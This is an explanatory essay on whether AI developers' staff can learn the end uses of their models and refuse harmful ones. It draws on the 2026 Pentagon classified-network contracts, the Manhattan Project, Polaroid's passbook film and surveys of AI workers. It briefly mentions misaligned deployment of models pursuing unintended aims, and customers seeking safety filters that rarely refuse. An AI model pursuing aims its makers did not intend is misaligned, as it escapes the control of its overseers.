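# Should AI developers know what their systems are used for, and be able to refuse?

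## What it means to know an end use and to refuse it

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models sell them to customers whose work the companies' staff often cannot see. Some employees and outsiders believe that the people who build a system should know what customers do with it and be able to refuse uses they judge harmful, as a safety check alongside law, contracts and company rules. The idea drew wide attention in 2018, when Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring AI into drone operations. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The idea returned in 2026 with the Pentagon's agreements to use commercial AI on classified networks, which are government networks for secret work that most of a supplier's staff cannot see into.

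Suppose an engineer spends a year making a model better at reading long files and connecting the facts in them. The company sells the model to hospitals and law firms, and the engineer has a fair idea of what they do with it. Then the company offers the same model to a military customer, which installs it on a classified network. An analyst there might use it to sort supply records, or to draw up a list of people to watch. The improvement helps with both tasks, and the engineer will probably never learn which one the analyst used it for.

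Something close to this happened to Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she joined in 2023 to work on AI that would route electricity through the grid more efficiently. She began to question her place there as she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply AI tools to Israel's military and weapons manufacturers. In April 2026 Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon. The next day she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday, and in October she resigned. In her parting letter she contrasted the hope that AI might help decarbonise power grids with the general-purpose AI that companies were racing to build.

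### End uses, misuse and misaligned deployment

An *end use* is what a customer does with an AI system, which may differ from what the developer (the company that trains the model and offers it) built or sold it for. A missile guidance system is largely used for what it was built for, so anyone who works on one knows roughly what it will do. A *general-purpose model* can do so many tasks that its design does not reveal its end uses. Google negotiated to supply Gemini for classified work, and the same model also drafts emails and summarises school reading.

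Knowledge of an end use comes in degrees. Staff may know only that the developer has a certain customer, or they may know the purpose the customer gave when it signed. They rarely know what the customer did with the model on a particular day, though they would often need to know this to tell a harmful use from a harmless one. Google employees raised this problem in April 2026, when they asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down classified work. In a letter quoted by The Next Web, they warned that harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

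*Misuse* is harmful use of a system that works as intended, so the harm lies in the customer's request. People disagree about which requests are harmful, and much of the dispute over military AI is about this. An officer may see lawful defence where an engineer sees misuse. A refusal lets the engineer act on that judgement but does not show that it is right.

*Misaligned deployment* means putting into use, inside or outside the company, a model that may pursue aims its makers did not intend. The customer may be blameless, or there may be no customer, because a developer can use a model on its own code and research before selling it to anyone. In cases of misuse, the customer has the facts and staff must find them out, but the staff who trained and tested a misaligned model are likely to see the first signs of trouble themselves. For them, the harder problem is holding back its release.

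### Who can refuse, and what a refusal stops

An employee can refuse an end use by declining to work on it, as Liguori did, and a company can refuse by declining to sell its technology for that use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked that nobody use its technology for mass surveillance in the United States or for automated warfare. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

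The model can also refuse, in a looser sense. Developers train models, and add software around them, to decline certain requests; these measures are called *safety filters*. On a classified network, the filters may be the only form of refusal left at the moment of use. But a filter works mainly on what the customer types, which may not reveal the purpose, and a customer can bargain for looser filters. The Intercept, the news site that published Biddle's article, reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for AI that would rarely refuse. Employees build the filters and would have to loosen them, so whether the model refuses depends in part on whether employees refuse to do that work.

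Refusals also differ in what they stop. An *opt-out* is an employee's refusal to take part personally, while the project goes on. Resignation is the most complete opt-out, but a manager can hire a replacement. A *veto* is a refusal that stops the project or the use. Google employees asked for a veto in their letter of April 2026. More than 600 signed it, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, and one organiser said that leaders "must reject classified workloads entirely for now", AFP reported. Google announced its contract within days. On 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

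Staff who want a veto usually have to create one by opting out together. If enough of them refuse, protest or leave, the project may do the company more harm than good. The harm they can cause is their *leverage*. Even when they win, they may stop only their own employer's involvement, because the customer can buy from another company. Google was one of several companies competing to fill the gap Anthropic had left.

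### A chain of four links

For staff knowledge and refusal to prevent a harm, four things have to happen in order:

1. Someone on the staff learns of the end use while there is still time to act.
2. That person is free to refuse, which means that the law and the employment contract allow it and that the price is one the person can bear.
3. The person does refuse.
4. The refusal changes what happens: the project stops, the contract changes or the customer gives up the use.

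Secrecy can keep staff from learning how their work will be used, and a company can dismiss those who object. People who know the use and could refuse without hardship may carry on because the work interests them or because they think it is right. A refusal may also affect the company too little to change anything.

The check is therefore weaker than any one of its links. If each link held half the time, independently of the others, refusal would stop about one harmful end use in sixteen. These figures are only illustrative, and in practice the links affect one another. For instance, a company that fears refusal has a reason to tell its staff less. The check can also work without a visible refusal, when a manager who expects staff to object turns a customer away at the start. Such decisions leave little trace, so a count of successful protests will not include them.

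How companies divide up work and screen customers affects whether staff learn of an end use. Contracts, professional codes and employment law affect whether they may refuse it. The record of staff protest since 2018 is the best guide to whether people do refuse and whether it makes a difference. Objections to weapons work and to sales abroad are much older than AI, and two earlier cases show failures at different steps between learning of an end use and refusing it effectively.

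### Joseph Rotblat and the Manhattan Project

Almost nobody in the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs, knew what their work was for. On 6 August 1945, in *Statement Announcing the Use of the Atomic Bomb on Hiroshima*, President Truman put employment at 125,000 during peak construction and said that over 65,000 people were still operating the plants. "Few know what they have been producing," he said. He explained that they saw great quantities of material go in and nothing come out, because the explosive charge was so small. The historian Alexandra Levy told Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* that officials deliberately kept the purpose from most of the more than 600,000 people involved. Many of them found out when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

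Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, knew what his work was for. He joined Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, because he believed the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using his. Four decades later, he described in *Rotblat Account* how that reason fell away. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year it became evident that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick dossier that made him out to be a spy. Rotblat showed that its main charges were false, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

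Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. The details are less certain. Brown, Rotblat's biographer, writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025) that the circumstances were "far more complicated than the moralistic account", though "no less noble". James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, saw clear advantages for British physics in having Rotblat back in Liverpool. Underwood, in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), reports that papers in the archive are inconsistent with some of what Rotblat wrote.

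On any version of the story, Rotblat opted out and the work on the bomb went on without him. The order to keep silent also hid his reasons from the colleagues most likely to share them. Rotblat recalled that Germany had been the main motive for many of the other scientists too. The reason he heard most often for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most scientists, in his view, were content to let others decide how to use their work. The lasting change was in his own life, as he moved into medical physics and became a leading figure in the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists from East and West together on arms control. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

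### Polaroid and the South African pass system

Two employees of Polaroid, the American maker of instant cameras, discovered an end use of its products by accident, without access to secrets. In September 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist, and Ken Williams, a photographer, noticed a mock-up of an identity card on a bulletin board at the company's offices in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It showed a colleague's face above the name of a South African mines department. Ramirez's *How Two African-American Employees Exposed Polaroid’s Role In Apartheid South Africa* reports that they spent their evenings in the library for the next two weeks. They learned that Polaroid made the photographs in the passbooks that the white minority government used to control where Black South Africans could live and work. The company's ID-2 system fitted in a suitcase and produced two colour photographs in sixty seconds,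 one for the passbook and one for a government file.

Polaroid at first denied the end use, and its sales arrangements made the denial easier. *Actions at Polaroid* (Contreas, 1971), an article that took the workers' side, quotes a company memorandum of 6 October 1970 in which Polaroid said there was no indication that the government used the ID-2 in its apartheid programme. An independent distributor, Frank and Hirsch, handled the sales, and the buyers were industrial firms and the South African army and air force. By then Hunter and Williams were handing out leaflets, and their group, the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, demanded that the company leave South Africa. On 21 October Polaroid announced in a second memorandum that it would stop selling any product, including film, that might be used in the passbook scheme.

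The company did not leave South Africa. It set up a committee of fourteen employees and sent four of them there, none from the protesting group. In January 1971 it announced what it called an experiment. Under the terms reproduced in Facing History & Ourselves' *What Is Ethical?*, Polaroid would keep doing business with private customers, end sales to the government, and improve pay and training for its distributor's Black workers. Hunter and Williams lost their jobs in winning this concession. Williams had already left in October 1970. The protesters said Polaroid had let Williams go, while Polaroid said Williams had resigned. Jones, a scholar of Black photography, recounts that Hunter testified against the company before a United Nations committee on 3 February 1971 and that Polaroid fired her a week later.

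The ban on government sales did not hold. In 1977 it became public that the distributor, Frank and Hirsch, was selling Polaroid film to the government for passbooks, against company policy, according to African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*. Robert Lenzner, a reporter at the *Boston Globe*, had uncovered the sales. On 21 November Polaroid cut all business ties with South Africa, the first major American firm to withdraw for political reasons, according to GBH Openvault's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa*. Jones counts the withdrawal as the workers' victory. The workers had certainly made the policy a public matter. But they won it within weeks, and it took a journalist to show, seven years later, that it was not working. By then the two employees with the strongest reason to check had long since stopped working at Polaroid.

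The protest also had effects outside Polaroid. Morgan argues in *The World Is Watching* (2015) that the company's experiment led other American firms to question their presence in South Africa and inspired student campaigns for divestment at Harvard and elsewhere.

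## Why staff refusal might prevent harm, and the case against it

A harmful use of an AI system usually needs the cooperation of many people who did not choose it. Engineers adapt the model to the customer's files, others keep it running, and if the safety filters get in the way, somebody has to loosen them. Any of these people may recognise a harm that the managers who signed the contract missed or chose to ignore, and may act before a court or a regulator hears of it, as Hunter and Williams did at Polaroid. The case for staff refusal as a safety check assumes that enough people are involved that one of them will probably speak up.

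### The chance that somebody objects

Suppose that n employees know about a harmful use and that each would object with probability p. One person stays silent with probability 1 − p. If each decides independently of the others, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one objects is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each informed person independently has a 2% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection is about 64% when 50 people know of the use and about 6% when 3 do. Three people would each need a 29% chance of objecting to match the fifty. A company that moves a project behind a security clearance therefore makes an objection much less likely, even if nobody becomes less willing to object. Informing more than 50 people raises the chance slowly, and it takes about 149 to reach 95%.

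The formula covers only two steps in preventing harm, learning of the use and objecting to it. It leaves out whether the objection changes anything, and it assumes that the objector is right.

### When the objector is wrong

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want the common good and can each take a step that affects the rest. If each acts only on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group, an effect the paper calls the "unilateralist's curse". Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains the link to auctions, where the winner is the person who valued the item most and so may have paid too much. A veto that any one employee can use has a similar flaw, because whoever thinks worst of the project makes the decision,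 however many colleagues have looked at the same facts and seen no harm.

If each informed employee wrongly objects to a harmless use 0.5% of the time, then by the same formula, 50 employees with a one-person veto would block about 22% of harmless uses. A company could instead require two objectors. The chance of at least two objections is the chance of at least one minus the chance of exactly one, which is n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1).

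| People who know | Objectors needed | Harmful uses blocked | Harmless uses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 64% | 22% |
| 50 | 2 | 26% | 3% |
| 3 | 1 | 6% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

Whether to require a second objector depends on how common harmful projects are and how bad they are. Suppose 100 projects in every 1,000 are harmful. A one-person veto would stop about 64 of them, along with 200 of the 900 harmless ones. A two-person veto would stop about 26 harmful projects and 24 harmless ones. The two-person rule therefore lets through nearly 40 more harmful projects and about 175 more harmless ones, so the one-person veto is better only if allowing a harmful project is more than about five times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That seems likely for a system that picks out people to arrest, but unlikely for one that answers customer complaints.

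Two objectors must also be able to find each other. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, he was under an order to keep silent, which made a second objection less likely. A company that wants to act on a single objection without giving one person a veto could let one person trigger a review and leave the decision to a larger group. A false alarm would then take some of the reviewers' time, but the project could go ahead.

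Bostrom and his co-authors concluded more broadly that people in this position should be slower to act alone on a judgement that the others do not share, which they called a "principle of conformity". *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay in reply, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not clearly support the principle. A rule that restrains mistaken dissenters also restrains those who turn out to be right, and nobody can be sure at the time who is right.

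### Why colleagues tend to object together or not at all

The formula assumes that each employee decides separately. But colleagues share an employer, and some of them took the job because they liked the work. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of AI professionals in the United States for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. People who had worked for an employer with Pentagon-funded research were more positive about such projects than others were, especially if they had worked on the projects themselves. Doing the work may have made them more positive, or people with doubts may never have taken those jobs. Either way, the people best placed to learn of a military use are less likely than their colleagues to object to it.

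Clustering of this kind can make an objection much less likely. Suppose that nobody on eight teams out of ten would ever object, and that each member of the other two would object with probability 10%. The average is still 2%, but the chance that anybody on a 50-person team objects falls from 64% to 20%, because most teams contain no objector. If the rule requires two objectors, the chance falls only from 26% to 19%. Clustered objectors are also more likely to have colleagues who would refuse with them, and several people who refuse together are harder to replace than one.

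Departures lower the average rate of objection. Liguori and Alex Turner both resigned from Google DeepMind, and Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes fighting the company's Pentagon deal from the inside. Companies also dismiss people who object, though the reasons are often in dispute. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three former employees say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Whatever the reason they left, they are no longer there to object to the next project. If departures cut the average rate of objection from 2% to 0.5%, at least one person on a team of 50 would object to a harmful use only 22% of the time.

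### What AI workers tell survey researchers

The 2% figure is an assumption, and surveys are the obvious source for a better one. Aiken and her colleagues emailed about 4,000 AI professionals between March and May 2020, and 160 answered. Asked in general about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about one imaginary contract. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those who read about augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in battle. Each of these groups had only about twenty people, so the gap between them is more trustworthy than either percentage.

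The researchers also asked what respondents would do if their own employer bid for the contract. Across all the contracts, 36% said they would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. That 20% would be opting out, and an employer could continue the project without them.

In another survey from those years, 524 people who had published at the leading AI conferences overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military work, particularly logistics. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the 2020 results with a 2021 survey of 1,178 software engineers by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. In the RAND survey, 71% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force without supervision, but only about 1% of the people RAND approached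 replied. CSET also notes that RAND asked about comfort, and that an engineer who is uncomfortable with a project may still work on it.

Evidence from 2026 suggests less resistance among people about to enter the industry. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked pay first among six considerations and ethical concerns last. Nearly half had no concern about the military using their labour, and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. If respondents had applied to a company linked to something that worried them, the survey showed them examples of what the company did. Only 55% of this group said the examples made them less likely to apply. Several gave the weak job market as their reason.

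The students also misjudged one another. Although 30% were concerned about military use, they guessed that only 17% of people in their field were. People who underestimate how many others share their concern have less reason to speak first, and a rule that requires two objectors makes them depend on a second person they don't expect to find. The sample is small and self-selected, and students are not employees facing an actual contract. Still, the finding suggests that a company or union could easily correct such misjudgments by asking employees what they think and publishing the answers.

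Worry about how people use AI is common among researchers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed responses. When asked an open question about what worried them most about AI, respondents most often named malicious use (10.6%) and incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), compared with 4% for alignment and control and 3% for existential risk. But 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and people who worry about misuse do not necessarily refuse any work because of it.

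These surveys measure feelings about imaginary contracts or about AI in general, so none of them yields a value for p, the chance that a particular person, on learning of a particular use, accepts the consequences of objecting. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that little research beyond individual cases examines how such concerns affect companies' willingness to work with the Pentagon. The surveys do show that objection depends heavily on the end use, so staff who know only that the Pentagon is a customer will object far less often than staff who know what it wants the system to do.

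### Someone else will do it

A refusal doesn't prevent harm if the employer can give the work to somebody else. Suppose a project needs 20 people and the company employs 200 who could do it. If only 42% of them are willing, as in the battlefield condition of the 2020 survey, the company still has 84 to choose from. It would run short only if more than 90% refused. But if a task needs 20 specialists and only 22 people can do it, three refusals are enough to hold it up. Refusals block work only when the company has too few replacements, and a large company has a strong incentive to make sure it has enough.

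Students in the 2026 survey commonly argued that if they turned a job down, the company would hire someone else. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his examples, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now does any villager noticeable harm, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover thought each bandit was still responsible for a share of the harm. His example is a good answer to an engineer who thinks one small improvement to a model cannot matter, but a weaker answer to one who would be replaced if she refused, because then the whole harm happens whether or not she takes part.

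Companies are in the same position as employees. A customer needs only one willing supplier, so the unilateralist's curse works against refusal. If each of the eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks independently refused a harmful use 90% of the time, all eight would refuse 43% of the time, and the customer would find a willing supplier the other 57%.

The argument also extends to countries. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025, in which 39% supported the development of AI weapons and 48% opposed it. Support for American AI weapons rose to 53% when the question supposed that another country was building them. This shows how persuasive people find the argument. Whether it is sound depends on what the rival would do if the United States held back, which can't be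 learned from a poll of Americans.

A good reply is that replacement takes time and money. A new hire has to learn the system, and a second-choice supplier may have a worse model. These delays and expenses can matter because companies abandon AI projects for many ordinary reasons. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviewed the literature on abandoned AI systems, collected cases from an incident database and surveyed practitioners. It grouped the causes into six categories. One was ethical concerns, and another included resistance from employees, users and activists. The rest included missing data, high costs, regulation and managers who lost interest. Refusal might therefore end a project that was already struggling, even if it would never stop a well-funded one.

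The calculation with eight independent suppliers ignores that refusals can spread. While Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon in February 2026, OpenAI was negotiating to extend ChatGPT to classified work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would push for the same limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Employees at rival laboratories signed open letters in support of Anthropic, and more than 100 Google workers wrote to their own leadership. The Pentagon still had other suppliers, but Anthropic's stand may have changed what some of them asked for.

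### Handing the work to someone less careful

A refusal might make things worse if a less careful replacement does the work. Refusing reduces expected harm only if the chance of replacement, multiplied by the harm the replacement would do, is smaller than the harm a careful person or company would do. If the replacement would do 20% more harm, refusing increases expected harm once the chance of replacement passes about 83%. At a 60% chance, refusing reduces expected harm by more than a quarter.

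The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated the problem in 1973 with the story of George, a chemist who needs work and opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches them. If George declines, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will push the research harder. A simple count of consequences favours taking the job. Williams thought this count missed something important because it treated George's deepest commitments as one more item to add up.

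The calculation also assumes that a careful person inside can make the work less harmful. In the 2020 survey, just under half of those who answered the question chose the chance to influence the Pentagon as a compelling benefit of working on its projects. A scrupulous scientist working on a missile or a chemical may be able to slow the research or argue about the design, but any restraint on a general-purpose model on a classified network has to be put into the contract and the safety filters beforehand. A careful supplier that gives way on both is no longer much more careful than its replacement, so k comes close to h.

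Every supplier can argue that the others would be less careful. If they all act on that argument, none of them refuses the customer. A company that defends staying on these grounds should be able to name a use it prevented, or a condition its competitors would not have secured.

### Elected governments and company staff

Even an effective refusal may be illegitimate. Joel Thayer makes this objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written after a federal judge set aside the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Thayer is a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government in a related case. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not build its product into military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". He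 says officials who answer to the American people should set the terms of war, and that a supplier that can withhold its technology creates a risk to operations even if it intends no sabotage.

Employees have a weaker mandate than companies do. Nobody elected them, and their views differ from the public's. Aiken and her colleagues found that AI professionals trusted the American military to develop AI less than the public did, but trusted the government in general more. If a few dozen engineers at one company could stop a lawful programme, their political views would outweigh other people's votes.

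The objection is weaker when the refusal is not a veto. An engineer who asks for another assignment overrules nobody, and a company that declines a contract leaves the government free to buy elsewhere or build the system itself. The objection is in tension with the claim that someone else will do the work, because if the government can easily find another supplier, it still makes the decision, and if it cannot, the refusal makes a difference. Critics of staff refusal can make either argument against a particular case, but not both at full strength.

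Thayer's argument is strongest when the customer is an elected government pursuing a policy that voters know about. It is weaker for classified uses, which voters cannot see and so cannot judge. It is also weaker when the customer has no electoral mandate. The government that bought Polaroid's film for passbooks denied most of its people the vote, so it could not claim a mandate from those who had to carry them. A private company that uses AI to screen tenants or monitor workers has no electoral mandate either, and neither does a developer that uses a model it does not fully trust for its own research.

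People may disagree about whether a use is lawful. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), 70% thought using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. 53% thought AI companies should be able to keep their technology out of uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% thought companies must give the military full access. Two-thirds said technology companies had a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government disagreed. These majorities make it hard to argue that company limits offend the public. But the questions were about companies, and a person who trusts a company's board to set limits may not want its engineers to do so. An opinion poll also lacks the authority of an election or a court.

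### Complicity

People may also refuse because they want no part in a harm, whether or not refusing prevents it. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) apply this thought to AI research and weapons. They use the scholar Michael Rothberg's term "implicated subject" for someone who contributes to an unjust system or benefits from it without controlling it or directly harming anyone. They think this describes AI researchers, whose methods end up in weapons and who receive salaries, grants and status from the same network of companies and military agencies. They see this position as a reason to refuse military collaborations where possible and to organise with others, not as a matter of guilt. They add that what a person can reasonably do depends on circumstances, since a senior professor has more influence than a junior researcher and an international student may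 run greater risks by protesting.

Their argument challenges a distinction that many AI workers rely on. Most respondents to the 2020 survey said they would be more willing to work on a Pentagon project if the money paid only for basic research, meaning research with no particular use in view. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite an analysis by Widder and colleagues of the Pentagon's grant announcements from 2007 to 2023. Widder's team concluded that the label "basic" gives scientists moral cover while drawing them into a military agenda. Some of the announcements listed long-term relationships between universities and the Pentagon, or the training of students for defence work, among the criteria for funding.

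Refusing work to avoid complicity can fail to reduce the harm, as when Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. But it may still make staff refusal a better check on harm. People who refuse only when it will make a difference have to wait until enough others have refused, and if everyone does this, nobody refuses. People who would refuse regardless can go first, and more cautious colleagues can then join them.

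Complicity is hard to limit, because anyone who improved a general-purpose model, or published a method that it uses, contributed something to all of its uses, good and bad. If that is enough to make a person complicit, the idea cannot help an engineer decide which job to refuse. In the 2026 survey, students who were concerned about military work drew a narrower line. They said that their comfort depended on what their own team would be doing, and one would have felt differently about a company that directly developed arms. This line is sensible for someone deciding whether to join a weapons team, but it is much less useful to an engineer who works on a general-purpose model, because her work is equally connected to all of the model's customers. Before she could draw any line, she would have to find out who is using her work and for what.

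## How the people who build a model lose sight of its uses

An engineer at a large AI developer could work there for years without learning what most customers do with her model. Up to six groups handle a model between training and end use. A training team builds it, and a product team turns it into a service. A cloud division, often at another company, hosts the service. An integrator, a firm that combines other companies' products into a finished system, adapts it for a buyer. The customer buys the system, and an operator uses it.

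Many sales skip some of these steps. Somebody who asks ChatGPT for a recipe is both customer and operator, and deals directly with OpenAI. A military analyst may be five handovers away from the training team. Researchers interviewed by the University of Cambridge (2023) said that each company in such a chain sees a different part of it.

### What each group can see

| Group | What its staff can usually see | What limits their view |
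|---|---|---|
| Training team | Training data, test results, general requests from customers | One improvement serves every customer |
| Product team | Account names, amount of use, sometimes prompts (what users type) | Privacy terms, zero data retention |
| Cloud division | Account names, bills, computing power used | Confidentiality terms, copies that customers run themselves |
| Integrator | What the system is for, and how people use it during set-up | The end of the project, classified networks |
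| Customer's managers | The purpose and the results | Large numbers of users |
| Operator | The prompt, the answer and what happens next | Software that hides which model did what |

Even a team that trains a model for one kind of customer learns only roughly what the work involves. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes how the company built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. Using direct feedback from the agencies, Anthropic made the models better at handling classified information, important languages and cybersecurity data, and less likely to refuse military requests. The people who did this knew who the customers were and what kind of material they read, but they could do the work without hearing about any particular operation.

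The product team can see more, as long as customers send their requests to the developer's own servers. But privacy terms limit which employees may read prompts, and for what reasons, so most of the team sees only statistics. Some business customers also negotiate *zero data retention*, an agreement that the developer will not keep prompts or answers after delivering the answer. Automated filters can still check each request as it is processed, but an employee who becomes suspicious a month later has no transcript to read. Customers usually have good reasons to ask for such terms. A hospital, for example, has to protect its patients' records and could not use a model whose makers were free to read them.

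If the customer buys the model through a cloud provider, the prompts may never reach the developer. The provider's staff know who the customer is and how much computing power it uses, but contracts usually bar them from reading its data. Microsoft, for instance, relied on its own business records when it reviewed the Israeli military's use of its cloud in 2025. A customer can also run a copy of the model on its own machines. If those machines are on a classified network, which is separate from the public internet, the copy sends nothing back to the developer.

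Developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, give up the ability to see how the model is used. Anyone can download the weights and run the model, and the developer can at most count the downloads.

Integrators know much more, because they design the system with the customer. The operator knows what happened on the screen but may not know which software was responsible. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of the custom applications built by Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the military. An analyst who reads a ranked list in one of these applications may be unable to tell how much of the ranking came from the model. So even a developer who could see the operator's whole screen might not learn what its model had contributed.

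Information also gets lost on its way from suppliers to users. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that users may not know about risks that suppliers built into a system, because suppliers keep the information confidential, have not noticed the risks, or created them only in combination with other suppliers. A developer may know that its model is unreliable at some task but not that a customer relies on it for that task, and the customer may not know about the weakness. Anthropic says it never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and does not trust it to work reliably there, but that warning is useful only if it reaches the people who might use Claude that way.

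### "Another person's job"

Contracts and networks explain why engineers cannot see how their work is ultimately used, but not why many don't expect to. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily agreed that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that dealing with it was the job of someone else in the supply chain.

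Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to *modularity*, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. A programmer who uses a module needs to know its inputs and outputs but can ignore how it works inside, which lets many people work on a large system at once. Widder and Nafus argue that engineers extend this habit to people, treating customers and those the software affects as details that belong to another module.

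The closer interviewees worked to a specific use, the more control they believed they had over harm. A researcher who had devised a general way to improve machine-learning models could not think of a worrying use specific to his work. An engineer compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a buyer uses to make gun barrels. Another engineer, who built demonstrations of machine translation, thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

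By that reasoning, somebody near the end of the chain should have accepted responsibility. One interviewee, a technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence customers, was glad that programme managers dealt with the users because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". He said the company was improving its procedures to keep him out of customer conversations. He was close enough to learn the end uses, but he and his employer preferred that he did not.

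Developers also lose sight of uses as a product gains clients. One man who studied how clients used a machine-learning framework knew all of them while the product was private, and knew that none did harm. He expected to lose track once the company released it publicly and had perhaps 10,000 clients. Another had worked closely with a customer on its own site to build a prototype, but could not find out what the customer did with the system afterwards. A company can choose to keep some of this knowledge. One firm offered the same framework both as an open-source download and as a download that required an email address, and an employee preferred the second because "we know who they are".

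Some engineers did want to know. One could not say whether the US Army used the framework he worked on, and said he would like to be told where and why people used his software. Another learned by accident what her work was for, as Hunter and Williams did at Polaroid. A client had asked her team for "object tracking". When she looked through the client's videos, she saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record a worker's rest as doing nothing. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they kept giving it low priority until the client went away.

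Her team's refusal seems to have stopped the work without a petition or a resignation, and it would not appear in any count of staff protests. It depended on her seeing the raw data, since a colleague who knew only the project's name would have had nothing to object to. The team also had a task it could delay, while the developer of a finished general-purpose model has no such task when a new customer signs up.

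Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, and the researchers found some participants through their own contacts. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Since then, many companies have built products on a few general-purpose models, so more of the most influential engineers now work far from the final use of their systems, where the interviewees felt least responsible.

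Engineers can reasonably argue that nobody can follow every use of a widely used tool, and that a company where every programmer had to approve every customer would build very little. Widder and Nafus partly agree, since they criticise ethics checklists that assume an engineer can see the whole system. They suggest that each company in the chain could add what it knows to a shared record of the model's limits, or that customers and suppliers could question one another as a normal part of buying. Their most radical proposal is to build systems together with the people who will use them, for one purpose at a time. Developers cannot build a general-purpose model this way, because they sell it before anyone knows all its purposes.

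### What companies keep from their own staff

A developer's managers usually know more about end uses than its engineers do, but they have reasons to keep that information to themselves. Customers ask for confidentiality, competitors would like to see the client list, and employees leak. Some managers also expect employees to object. Google kept Dragonfly, its plan for a censored search engine in China, to a few hundred employees until The Intercept reported on it in August 2018. In 2026, Google reportedly signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon without announcing it internally.

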